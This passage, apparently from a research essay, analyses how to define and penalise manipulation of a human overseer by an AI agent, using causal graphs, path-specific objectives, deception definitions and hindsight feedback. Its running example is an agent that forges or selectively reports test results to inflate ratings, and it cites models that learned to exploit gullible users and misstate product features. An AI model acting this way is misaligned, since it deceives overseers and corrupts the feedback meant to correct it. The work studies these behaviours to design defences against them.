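*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, treats manipulation as covert and also applies another common criterion, whether influence works through reasons a person can consciously evaluate. Persuasion can work this way, while manipulation often exploits emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to avoid that scrutiny.

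It is hard to decide what counts as avoiding scrutiny. Under a strict reading, an influence avoids scrutiny only if it produces behaviour without deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Guilt trips and flattery then don't qualify, because their targets still deliberate. Under a loose reading, any non-rational influence qualifies, including dressing well for an interview and graphic warnings about smoking. Counting emotions as a kind of reason avoids this result, but doesn't settle which emotional appeals are manipulative.

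Ada's three passes are a problem for both readings, because the selective report worked through her reasoning. A person ends up at 96% only by responding correctly to the evidence in front of her. Massimo Renzo's account fits this case better. He argues that a manipulator exploits a person's ability to respond to reasons in order to undermine her efforts to respond to them well. One objection to accounts of this type, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that there are many notions of reason. Ada had a good reason to favour X given the evidence she had seen, but not given the evidence the agent had.

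Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone for whom "a bad reason can work as well as, or better than, a good one." An agent that maximises Ada's ratings fits this description, since the doctored report earned it 9.5 and the honest one 8.

Emotional appeals need a more specific test of honesty, which is whether the emotion suits the situation. Robert Noggle argues in an early account of manipulation that an emotion falls short of its ideal when it doesn't. Suppose Ada is choosing between two brakes, X and Y. X has failed a safety test, and the agent shows her a photograph of a crash caused by the same fault. The photograph gives her no new statistics, but it alarms her and she rejects X. Her alarm suits the danger, so the appeal seems honest. If the fault caused only one crash in a hundred million journeys, the same photograph would mislead her. Between those extremes, people can reasonably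 disagree about how much alarm a risk deserves.

Suppose the agent supports Y with a simulation that would take Ada years to audit. If she accepts the result, she is relying on the agent rather than on reasons she has evaluated. People rely on doctors and bridge engineers in the same way, which is reasonable as long as the expert is reliable. If the agent recommends the better design nine times out of ten, and Ada starts with no view about which is better, she should be 90% confident in its recommendation. If it recommends whichever design suits it, she should stay at 50%. The agent's message could be identical in both cases, so she needs to know the agent's record, which depends on past cases that somebody could check. The agent could also win her trust by making her doubt her own judgment, which is a familiar manipulative tactic.

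### What the agent is trying to do

An intention to mislead would distinguish the doctored report from an honest mistake. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour will affect some objective, which doesn't require claims about machine minds. They also discuss a more exact definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, an agent intends an action it took if it could have done something else and expected no alternative to serve its objective better.

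By this test, Ada's agent intends to influence her whichever report it sends, so that intention can't separate an honest report from a manipulative one. The relevant intention is the narrower one of making her believe something the agent thinks is false, which is close to the usual definition of deception. This covers the forged figures and the three selected passes, but not the teacher's mistake or the photograph that matches the danger.

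That intention is difficult to find in an AI system because the definitions refer to what the agent wants and expects to happen, and developers can't simply read either from a language model. Carroll and colleagues see some promise in tools for inspecting a model's internals. They also describe tests that change the effects of a system's actions and check whether it adapts. If it changes its behaviour in a way that preserves its influence over someone, the influence looks planned. But a good teacher also adapts when a pupil misses the point. To tell a manipulator from a good teacher, a tester would also have to change the facts and see whether the agent starts arguing for a different conclusion.

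Requiring intention also leaves out some cases that look like manipulation. Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate others just by wanting a result and being reckless about how they get it. Kate Manne's example is Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan doesn't consciously mean to make them feel guilty, but her presents do, and she seems to be manipulating them. An algorithm that tests variations of a website and keeps whatever increases purchases can end up using the same methods a human manipulator would choose. In the simulated therapy experiment, a language model learned through training to exploit gullible users without needing a plan.

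Michael Klenk's proposal for such cases is that manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals reasons to them. An agent trained purely on ratings fits this description even when its best option is to send Ada a true and complete report, so under Klenk's definition it manipulates her while teaching her. The definition identifies an agent whose honesty depends on what gets rewarded, but a designer needs another test to tell whether a particular message is honest.

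### Benefit and approval

Whether an influence does harm is a poor guide to whether it is manipulative, though harm seems the most practical thing to look for. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition by Richens and co-authors, in which an action harms someone overall if she would have been better off on balance without it. The well-meant lie doesn't harm Ada in this sense if it leads her to choose the design worth 9 instead of the one worth 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who uses a manipulative tactic to stop a woman from going back to an abusive partner she has freely decided to leave. This may be justified, but it would have been better to find another way to help her. Honest information can also do harm, for example when a correct diagnosis frightens someone out of seeking treatment.

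Harm is also difficult to establish without taking sides. It has to be measured against a baseline, and Carroll and colleagues ask what designers should do if people would have become more polarised anyway. The well-meant lie deprives Ada of information, but that loss won't show up in any single decision.

A designer could instead ask people which kinds of influence they accept. Approval afterward is weak evidence, as Alice's satisfaction with her assistant showed. Approval beforehand works better if the question is about the method rather than the result. Before seeing any tests, Ada prefers X and would reject an offer to be talked into Y. But she would presumably agree to see all the results, whichever design they favoured, and would refuse to see only those that favoured one design.

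But approval alone can't define manipulation. In medical ethics, consent obtained by manipulation is commonly considered invalid, so defining manipulation by consent requires a separate test of whether the consent was manipulated. People also knowingly accept tricks from magicians and novelists. Someone who keeps offering sound arguments after being asked to stop is overstepping, but doesn't seem to be manipulating anyone. For recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users beforehand what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on a site next month, and then asking whether they approve of the change. They warn that companies have conflicts of interest over some of these wishes, and that respecting other wishes may be ethically unacceptable.

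### Five cases compared

The table applies each criterion to the cases above and to one new case, a change in values. In the new case, the agent says openly that it wants Ada to care more about price and less about speed, and it brings her to do so by telling her true stories about customers who couldn't afford the product. The table assumes that the photograph's emotional effect suits the danger and that the uncheckable simulation is correct.

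| What the criterion requires | Three selected passes | Well-meant lie | Emotional appeal | Uncheckable evidence | Change in values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every statement is true | Acceptable | Manipulative | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| The method is open | Manipulative | Manipulative | Acceptable | Unclear | Acceptable |
| It works through her reasoning | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
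| The agent doesn't intend to mislead | Manipulative | Manipulative | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| She benefits | Manipulative | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unclear |
| She would approve of the method beforehand | Manipulative | Manipulative | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unclear |

Requiring that the agent not intend to mislead gives the most plausible verdicts in the first four cases, but it is the hardest to check. None of the six criteria reliably deals with nagging, which is open and truthful and can be for the person's own good.

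Shlomo Cohen concludes that manipulation has no necessary and sufficient conditions, only features that an influence can have more or fewer of, so there is no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes people can skip the definition and ask what makes an influence objectionable. This advice is useful for oversight, where a workable question is whether Ada would judge differently if she knew what the agent had left out and how it had chosen what to include. She would for the selected passes and the forged figures, but not for the photograph that suits the danger. For the simulation, the answer depends on the agent's record. The question doesn't help with nagging, where she already knows everything, or with the stories about customers.

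### Beliefs and preferences

A belief is about how things are, and a preference is about what to choose or care about. After the honest report, Ada still wants the same things from a design, but she has learned which one provides them. After the customers' stories, she has the same test results but weighs them differently.

A correction to a belief is easier to judge than a change in priorities because there is something to compare the new belief with. Given Ada's starting point, the test results determine how likely she should think it is that X is sound, and an engineer who had never met her could work out the answer of 0.003%. No calculation gives the right weight for price against speed. Ada could say what weight she thinks is right, but her answer may differ before and after the agent changes her priorities, as Bob's did.

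Noggle's early account has the same gap. The ideal for a belief is truth, which people can often check. It is harder to say what makes a desire faulty, and a test can rarely settle the question.

Beliefs and preferences also mix. The stories about customers teach Ada something about who buys the product, and they also move her. Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI system may represent the world in categories that don't match human ones, with no clean boundary between a person's beliefs and preferences. Its planning might then change what Ada wants without any step that an inspector would recognise as an attempt to do so.

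Some writers on AI alignment judge a change in someone's values by the process that produced it, rather than by whether the new values are good. They call the change legitimate or illegitimate, borrowing a term from political philosophy, where legitimacy often depends on an institution's procedures. Suppose two engineers both come to care about making products easy to repair. One spent a year working with a repairer, argued with him often and could have left at any time. The other used an AI assistant that praised her whenever she mentioned repair and steered her away from colleagues who disagreed. Nobody objects to the value they now share, so any objection must be to how the assistant changed her mind. A natural test is whether the process left each engineer able to notice the change, hear the other side and reconsider.

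The test has hard cases. People sometimes deliberately give up the power to reconsider, as Alice did when she asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. Her self-determination doesn't settle whether the assistant should refuse, because she exercised it both in making the rule and in asking for an exception. Someone might also be glad of a change, with full knowledge and after careful thought, even though an illegitimate process caused it.

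An overseer can at least apply the test in practice by asking whether she can get the relevant information from someone other than the agent, and whether the agent interferes with those other sources. Ada does badly by this standard because she relies on her agent for the test results.

### How developers word the line

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, lists manipulation and undermining human autonomy among the uses the company will not allow in any deployment. That principle doesn't define manipulation. Elsewhere the document recommends giving users the information they need to make their own decisions, as one way to limit the harm from a model's errors.

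OpenAI's earlier post *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the aim as not steering users with an agenda. That wording suits a tutor who sets out the evidence better than an adviser who openly argues for one plan. An agent that tells Ada "I think you should choose Y, and here are all the results" is open about its agenda but still has one.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe changes that deal with particular kinds of influence. The October 2025 version added a section discouraging language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Such language can be sincere and open, so the criteria of truth and openness would not rule it out. An update on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for teaching because an assistant that notices a false premise has to decide whether to correct it.

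Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules. Anthropic accepts that this makes behaviour somewhat less predictable, and thinks clear rules make most sense where errors would be severe, where individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. It asks Claude, its AI model, to be forthright, non-deceptive and non-manipulative. In Ada's case, being forthright would mean sending the honest report without being asked, and the other two requirements would rule out the doctored one. Relying on judgment makes sense if Cohen is right that manipulation has no sharp boundary, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to establish that a model has manipulated someone.

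Even with written norms, a person or program still has to judge whether a given answer complies. OpenAI trains its models to follow its document but says they don't yet fully reflect it. A reviewer who saw X's three passes but had no record of the seven failures would find nothing to object to in the agent's report.

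## Whether a causal graph can carry the distinction

The diagrams so far have put all of Ada's judgment in one node, so an objective has had to count all of the agent's influence on her or none of it. A designer could instead split the node, giving evidence one path to the rating and feeling another:

**agent's message → evidence Ada has seen → her beliefs about the designs → rating**

**agent's message → her mood → rating**

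A path-specific objective could then protect Ada's mood while leaving her beliefs open to influence, so the agent would still be rewarded for teaching her but not for flattering her.

### Cutting the path through mood

This works against flattery. Suppose the agent can send Ada only one message, which can be the honest report, the doctored report or a compliment. The compliment puts her in a good mood, which adds 3 to her rating of whatever the agent delivers, but sending it lowers the agent's score by 0.5. The table shows the agent's score for every choice of which paths to cut. When the objective cuts a path, it uses the mood or beliefs Ada would have had if the agent had sent nothing.

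| Message and design | Both paths kept | Mood path cut | Evidence path cut | Both paths cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, X | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Compliment, X | 8.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Honest report, Y | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Doctored report, X | 9.5 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The honest report doesn't score highest in any column. If the agent couldn't forge a report, cutting the mood path would be enough, because the honest report would then score 8 and the compliment 5.5. But the doctored report scores highest whenever the mood path is cut and the evidence path is open. Closing the evidence path makes the honest report score lower than silence.

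Adding more nodes between the message and the rating doesn't separate the honest report from the doctored one. Ada reads either report, takes its figures as evidence, forms a belief and rates the design. Cutting this path at any point removes the effect of both reports. A designer could divide the evidence into a genuine part and a forged part, with an arrow for each, but someone would first have to work out which part was which, and that information isn't in Ada's head.

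### Tying the evidence to the test results

The graph also needs a node for the test results. In what economists call Bayesian persuasion, a sender tries to influence a receiver by choosing what signals to send. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Sequential Persuasion Process with Unobserved Confounding* (2025) draws this as a causal graph. The signal depends on the true state of the world and on the sender's policy, its rule for choosing signals. The receiver's belief depends on both the signal and the policy, because a receiver who knows the policy will take it into account when interpreting the signal.

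Ada's case has the same structure, except that she doesn't know her agent's policy and assumes that it forwards whatever the tests found. The two reports still don't differ in their arrows. They differ in how the report depends on the results. Let $R_t$ be the report Ada would receive if the test results were $t$. An honest agent satisfies

$$R_t = t \quad \text{for every } t.$$

An agent that always forges praise for X sends the same report for every $t$, and one that shows three passes whenever it has them sends the same report whether there were three passes out of ten or ten out of ten.

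A tester can check that an agent's report matches the results by changing the results in a trial run and seeing whether the report still matches. An arrow in a causal graph can't express this condition, because an arrow from the results to the report means only that the report may depend on the results in some way. If an agent always reported the opposite of the results, its report would depend on them as closely as an honest agent's would.

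Designers can also enforce the condition by recording the results in a log that the agent cannot alter. The agent then chooses only whether to open the log for Ada. The objective keeps the path from that choice through her beliefs and cuts the paths from her mood and from anything the agent writes. If opening the log lowers the agent's score by 1, as the honest report did, the agent scores 8 by opening the log and delivering Y. It scores 6 by staying silent and delivering X, and 5.5 by forging a report, because the objective excludes the forgery's effect on her. So the agent shows Ada the real results, and she gets the design worth 9.

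Cutting arrows works here because the designers have already made the log secure. The missing arrow from the agent to the log only records that fact, and if the agent finds a way to edit the log, the diagram is wrong. The agent must also have no influence over which tests enter the log, or it could run only those that X is likely to pass.

A secure log doesn't stop the agent from steering Ada by choosing what to show her. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) models players who take turns and can truthfully reveal information during the game. Each disclosure rules out some ways the game might continue. In the basic model, disclosures can steer the game along any theoretically possible path. The amount of information needed grows only in proportion to the game's length, even though a game of 20 moves with two options each has over a million paths. Designers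 would therefore have to open the log in full or fix in advance which parts Ada sees.

The log also leaves the agent with no reward for explaining anything, even if Ada can't interpret the results without help, because the objective doesn't count the causal path through explanation.

### A node that feeds both paths

To cut the mood path, the designer must also estimate the rating Ada would give if the report had affected her beliefs but not her mood. That rating may be impossible to measure, because whatever makes her understand the report may also affect her mood.

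The same problem arises in medicine. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics as though they had never received AZT. To count pneumonia's direct effect on survival, they need to know the pneumonia a patient gets with AZT. To exclude its effect through antibiotics, they need to know the pneumonia the same patient would have had without AZT, and no trial can observe both in the same patient. The corresponding question about painkillers can be answered, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

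Avin and colleagues call a node like pneumonia a recanting witness, because it has to change its story. Let $g$ be the set of arrows whose effects the researcher wants to keep. A node $W$ is a recanting witness for the effect of $Z$ on $Y$ if it meets three conditions:

- A directed path within $g$ leads from $Z$ to $W$.
- A directed path within $g$ leads from $W$ to $Y$.
- Another directed path leads from $W$ to $Y$ and uses at least one arrow outside $g$.

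If there is a recanting witness, experiments can't determine the path-specific effect, even if researchers can set every variable in the graph to any value. Experiments can determine it if there is no recanting witness and no hidden factor influences two or more of the variables.

Farquhar and colleagues cite this theorem, but their sentence appears to contain a stray negation. As printed, it means that the effect is impossible to identify if and only if there is *no* such node. They evidently understand the theorem correctly, because their next sentence uses an example of such a node in their own setting to explain why experiments can't identify the effects they need. Their example is the part of the world that the agent may freely influence, which affects later rewards both directly and by changing the delicate state. The problem therefore arises in most tasks that last more than one step.

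An invented example shows why experiments can't settle the question. An agent can send a large group of overseers a short or a long version of an honest report, and both versions include friendly remarks. Whichever version they receive, half of the overseers read it closely, and those who do understand the results and warm to the agent. Each overseer rates the work 8 if they both understand the results and feel warm towards the agent, and 4 otherwise. The designer wants to reward understanding but not warmth, so the objective scores the long version using the understanding it produces and the warmth the short version would have produced.

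| | The same half reads both versions closely | Each half reads a different version closely |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the short version | 6 | 6 |
| Average rating of the long version | 6 | 6 |
| Average rating if everyone reads closely | 8 | 8 |
| Average rating if nobody reads closely | 4 | 4 |
| Path-specific score of the long version | 6 | 4 |

Every experiment gives the same result for both groups, including one that sets people's understanding and warmth directly. But in the second group, different halves read each version closely, so nobody has both the understanding from the long version and the warmth from the short one, and the path-specific score is 4. The short version is the default and scores 6 in both groups. If the long version earned the agent one extra point for some other reason, it would score 7 in the first group and 5 in the second, so the agent should send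 it only to the first. Showing the same person both versions wouldn't distinguish the groups, because reading one version would affect how that person reads the other.

### Ways round the problem

Avin and colleagues point out that the problem disappears in linear models. If understanding and warmth each added 2 points to a baseline rating of 4, regardless of the other, the path-specific score would be 6 in both groups. But feeling warm towards an agent might make an overseer more willing to believe its evidence, and then the effects wouldn't simply add.

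Another remedy is to assume that what a person would do in one situation is independent of what the same person would do in the other. In the example, this would mean that a quarter of the overseers would read both versions closely, a quarter neither, a quarter only the first, and a quarter only the second. The path-specific score would then be 5, which is wrong for both groups. Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, notes that researchers can't easily test such an assumption. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still describes the standard effects as generally impossible to identify without stronger assumptions.

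Some statisticians estimate a narrower effect instead. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) and *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) hold the witness at one value, which excludes any effect that passes through it. That suits a medical question about a single mechanism. With overseers, it would give the agent no credit for the understanding that people gained by reading closely, which is the teaching the designer wanted to keep. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) replaces the definition with one that experiments can estimate even when there is a witness. A designer who used it would have to show again that the resulting objective removes the agent's reason to influence the overseer's mood.

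*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that two nodes can also create the same conflict together if an unobserved factor affects both, and one is on a path the researcher keeps while the other is on a path the researcher cuts. Suppose the report affects Ada's beliefs and her mood separately, with no close reading in between. If she is tired that day, her tiredness may affect both how well she understands the report and how it makes her feel. Researchers could rule out such a shared cause only by measuring everything that affects both.

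Farquhar and colleagues reply that designers can calculate these effects by simulating the same person in both situations. The estimates are then only as accurate as the simulated person. They add that their approximations remove the incentive to control the delicate state even when the estimates are inaccurate.

The same reply only partly works for a split overseer. If the objective uses a fixed value for Ada's warmth, the agent gains nothing by charming her, however wrong that value is. But the designer split the node to reward teaching, and an inaccurate value can make the agent choose the wrong report. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that in real settings it is unclear how to divide the world into nodes, and that psychological states such as beliefs can be hard to observe. A graph with separate nodes for mood and belief requires the designer to separate those two states and observe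 them.

### One structure, two stories

Even a perfect causal model might not show which influence is acceptable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues this with two examples. In one, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In the other, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out, which energises her, or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being left alone 10 and a nudge −100. Once energised, she rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and will object.

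These numbers match Bob's, and the two cases also have the same states, actions and rules of change. Yet many people would side with Bob as he was before the influence and with Diana as she is after it. A rule that looks only at the formal structure must treat the two cases alike, so a system that follows it and starts at random in one of them will sometimes do the wrong thing. Carroll, Foote and their co-authors conclude that even if one behaviour is correct, the structure alone may not identify it. Their model includes the ratings as well as the causal relations, so a graph, which has only the arrows, contains less information.

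They admit that nudging Diana could be paternalistic, but the argument doesn't depend on her case. It requires only some pair of situations that have the same structure and call for different behaviour.

One objection is that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll, Foote and their co-authors accept that their result partly relies on that omission, but say designers will find it very hard to get all the morally relevant information from people, especially through ratings. They also think two people could truly have the same ratings in situations that call for different treatment, particularly if nobody can compare the strength of one person's ratings with another's.

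The objection succeeds for factual questions. Suppose the tests favour Y and the agent forges a report praising X. In a second case, the tests favour X and the agent honestly sends the same report. The message, the evidence Ada sees, her beliefs, her mood and her rating are the same in both cases. A graph with only those nodes can't distinguish the two cases, but a graph that also has a node for the test results can, and a log can supply that node's value.

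The right variables are harder to find for Bob and Diana. Truth separates them if the conspiracy theories are false and the trainer's claims about exercise are true, but the trainer might make no claims and simply play music that gets Diana moving. Consent separates them if Diana hired the trainer and Bob never asked for the videos, but Bob might once have asked the system to show him views that challenged his own. A variable for whether the influence worked through reasoning might even favour the wrong case, since a conspiracy video can consist entirely of arguments, though bad ones, while encouragement to exercise need not contain any.

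This search could in principle end, because a list of variables that included every morally relevant fact would by definition separate every pair. But the designer makes the moral judgment when choosing the variables. A designer who adds a node for consent has already decided that consent matters and what counts as consent. That is manageable for one product with a known purpose. Carroll, Foote and their co-authors are more worried about systems such as social media, where the choice of content can affect hobbies, travel plans and party loyalties, and nobody can work out the right variables for each in advance.

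### Causal definitions of intention and deception

Some researchers have added definitions of an agent's intentions and beliefs to causal models. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a definition of intention that builds on work by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Under this definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if it would be willing to switch to another policy were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

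The paper illustrates this with a game between a defender, who may be strong or weak, and an attacker, who can't tell which. The defender is usually strong, so its best policy is always to defend, and the attacker's best reply is to attack only if the defender retreats. If the attacker's choice were fixed at not attacking, the defender would be content to defend when strong and retreat when weak, which would honestly reveal its strength. So when it always defends, it intends to prevent the attack.

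Ada's agent passes the test whether it sends the forged report or the honest one. If her rating of X were guaranteed to be 10, the agent would keep quiet and score 10 instead of the 9.5 it gets by forging the report. If her rating of Y were guaranteed to be 9, it would keep quiet and score 9 instead of the 8 it gets by telling the truth. The test does separate an effect the agent aims at from a side effect. If the honest report also cheered Ada up, and her mood didn't affect her rating, guaranteeing her good mood would give the agent no reason to stop sending the report.

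Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors define deception in causal models of games in terms of truth and belief as well as intention. Their definition follows a philosophical account in which to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. For example, a weak defender who stands firm deceives an attacker who concludes that the defender is strong. A strong defender who stands firm follows the same policy on the same graph but deceives nobody, because the attacker's belief is true.

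In Ada's case, the definition makes the distinction that cutting arrows could not. The doctored report, the three selected passes and the well-meant lie all count as deception if the agent means them to mislead her, and the honest report doesn't. The definition should even cover an agent that sends the same forged figures whatever the tests found, because it requires only that the agent not hold the belief, not that it believe the opposite.

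These definitions refer only to an agent's behaviour, including how it would behave in other circumstances, but a tester still needs to know whether the overseer's belief is true. The tester can check a belief about test results against a log, but may have nothing to check a prediction about a product's sales in five years against when the agent makes its recommendation.

The definition also leaves out manipulation that involves no false belief, such as nagging or a sincere compliment timed to win approval. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats deception as a special case of manipulation, so an objective that penalised only deception would leave other forms of manipulation unpenalised.

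### Manipulation as covert influence

If manipulation has to be both intentional and covert, an agent whose objective protects Ada's judgment can't manipulate her, because it doesn't aim to influence her. To allow teaching, a designer would have to rely on covertness rather than intent, but no particular arrow in the causal graph represents covertness.

The graph of Bayesian persuasion suggests a causal test for part of the distinction. An experimenter keeps the message the same, tells the overseer the rule by which the agent chose it, and sees whether her belief changes. Ada was 96% confident that X was sound when she took three selected passes for the whole record, and 62% confident when she knew how the agent had picked them. A complete set of results would have the same effect whether or not she knew the rule. To run this test, the experimenter must know the agent's rule or estimate it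 by giving the agent many sets of results and recording what it reports.

The test is narrower than the usual idea of manipulation as hidden influence. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) also criticises that idea because it includes some influence that isn't manipulation and leaves out some that is.

Another proposal places the line at a person's boundary. It draws on the researcher Andrew Critch's account of boundaries, which uses the idea of a Markov blanket. This is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from its surroundings, so that the outside affects the inside only by way of the blanket. A bacterium's membrane is a rough example, since it controls what passes through its channels. For a person, the blanket would include the skin and, for information, the person's interpretation of what they see and hear. Let $H_t$ be the person's inner state at time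 $t$, $B_t$ the blanket and $E_t$ the surroundings. The boundary holds if

$$P(H_{t+1} \mid H_t, B_t, E_t) = P(H_{t+1} \mid H_t, B_t).$$

If the surroundings still affect the person once the blanket is taken into account, some influence has bypassed the blanket. The proposal defines irresistible manipulation as such influence, and treats influence that the person lets in through the usual channels as acceptable.

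Tom Everitt, a co-author of much of the work on incentives, agrees that bypassing someone's rational deliberation, which is roughly what he means by covert influence, is an important kind of manipulation. But he questions how much the blanket adds. Covert and open influence both arrive through the eyes and ears, so someone would have to define the blanket so that covert influence bypasses it and open influence doesn't. He considers this difficult, and it is most of the task of defining manipulation.

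Ada's case supports his doubt. Both reports reach her through reading and interpretation, so neither bypasses the blanket. Redefining the blanket as her critical reasoning does not change this, because she reasons correctly from the forged figures. The proposal fits lying less well than it fits influence a person has no chance to evaluate, such as a drug in a drink.

According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), causal models make precise what it means for an AI system to be honest, deceptive or manipulative. Recent definitions of manipulation, however, tend to use words that are hard to express in a graph. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* defines it as influence that deliberately circumvents a person's capacity to reason or diminishes it. A graph could show circumvention as a path from the message to the decision that avoids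 a node for the person's reasoning, if designers could measure such a node. But diminishing someone's capacity to reason changes how that node responds to evidence and need not involve a separate path.

A tester could look for that kind of damage by measuring how strongly Ada responds to evidence. The real test results would normally lower her rating of X from 6 to 1. Suppose the agent tells her that the laboratory is careless, and the same results then lower her rating only to 5. The agent has damaged her ability to learn from the laboratory if it is competent, but has taught her something useful if it is careless, and the tester would measure the same change in both cases.

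## Objectives that let some influence through

A designer can't determine from a causal graph alone which influence to reward, but an objective can also draw on marked answers, a second person's opinion, later consequences, or what the overseer agreed to beforehand. A baseline that includes honest reporting lets some influence through, and so does requiring that every self prefer the policy to inaction. Six other proposals would let more influence through or make it easier to correct an objective that lets the wrong kind through.

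As before, Ada rates design X 6 and design Y 2 if the agent sends nothing, 1 and 9 after the honest report, and 10 and 0 after the doctored report praising X. The agent loses 1 by sending the honest report and 0.5 by sending the doctored one.

### Paying for understanding separately

A designer can protect the overseer's ratings from the agent's influence and separately reward the agent for what the overseer learns. The overseer answers questions whose answers the designer already knows, and the agent's reward increases with the number she gets right.

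Suppose the designer asks Ada yes-or-no questions about the test results, marks her answers against a log the agent can't alter, and gives the agent up to 4 points based on her score. She gets half right by guessing, all right after the honest report, and all wrong after the doctored one. The objective scores each design by the rating she gave beforehand.

| Message and design | Score for the design | Quiz points | Cost of message | Agent's total |
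|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, X | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Honest report, X | 6 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Honest report, Y | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Doctored report, X | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The agent tells Ada that Y is better and then delivers X, because her old ratings still determine the score for the design. The designer can fix this by having the agent use today's reward function, which scores each decision with the ratings Ada holds when the agent makes it. The agent then sends the report to earn the quiz points, finds at delivery that Ada now rates Y 9, and delivers Y. When it chooses the message, it ignores later changes in her ratings, so it has no reason to forge a report to raise them.

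The method works only for questions the designer can mark, and a designer who knew all the answers could tell Ada directly. The quiz is useful when the designer can establish a few answers and wants the agent to teach the rest too. This requires questions the agent can't predict. If the quiz is worth $w$ points and covers the test results with probability $q$, an honest report raises the agent's expected quiz score by $qw/2$, so the agent gains overall from reporting honestly only if $qw/2 > 1$. When $q$ is one in ten, the quiz has to be worth more than 20 points, twice the highest rating Ada gives any design. Raising $w$ also increases what the agent can gain by exploiting flaws in the quiz, for example by drilling Ada in answers she doesn't understand.

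An agent that can tell which topics the designer can grade will teach only those. This is plausible, because the model in the simulated therapy experiment drew a similar distinction between users. Questions about what Ada ought to value have no known answers, so the designer can't use a quiz to reward the agent for improving her values or penalise it for corrupting them.

### A different rater, or a later rating

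Another option is to have one person learn from the agent and another rate it. Suppose Ada's colleague Ben rates the designs and never reads the agent's messages. If he has his own copy of the test results, he rates X 1 and Y 9. The agent then delivers Y and scores 9, but it tells Ada nothing, because her beliefs don't affect its reward. To make it teach her, Ben also has to check what it sent her and give credit for a complete and accurate report. Any credit above 1 point is enough.

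If Ben doesn't have the results, the arrangement depends on keeping him away from Ada, because even a little influence from her can make forgery better for the agent than silence. Suppose he starts with her ratings of 6 and 2, talks to her after she has read the agent's report, and moves a share $s$ of the way towards her new ratings. Forging a report and delivering X earns the agent $5.5 + 4s$, which beats the 6 it gets for silence once $s$ exceeds one eighth. Sending the honest report and delivering Y earns $1 + 7s$, which beats silence only when $s$ exceeds five sevenths.

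The designer could instead separate the two roles in time. If Ada rates the designs before she reads anything, the agent delivers X, as it did with frozen ratings. Rating later doesn't help by itself, because an agent that plans far enough ahead will influence her before she rates. A later rating does help if she has by then learned something the agent can't control, such as how the design performed.

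### Feedback in hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, developed a training method around this idea. They argue that a rating given at the end of a conversation depends on what the person expects to happen next, and the AI can influence those expectations. Let $z$ be the person's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world, and $EU(s,z)$ the utility the person can expect given both. Ordinary feedback rewards the first of these values, and hindsight feedback the second:

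$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[EU(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}[EU(s,z)].$$

Here $b$ is the person's belief about the world, and $P^W$ is the prediction made by a separate program, the world model. The AI can raise the foresight value by making the person too optimistic. It can't alter $P^W$ if the designers keep the conversation out of the world model's input. The conversation still affects $z$ and, through $z$, the person's decisions. Advice that improves those decisions therefore raises the hindsight value, so the objective rewards useful teaching.

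Liang and colleagues tested this on chatbots that help people shop, choose restaurants or select courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see eight features of each of three products, and the customer couldn't. A language model played the customer, talked to the chatbot and decided whether to buy. Raters giving hindsight feedback also learned whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. Training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied, but the true value of their decisions fell below zero. One model trained this way told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two products had one, when neither did. The model trained on hindsight feedback said that none of the three did.

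The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of models trained each way. True utility was −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
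| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

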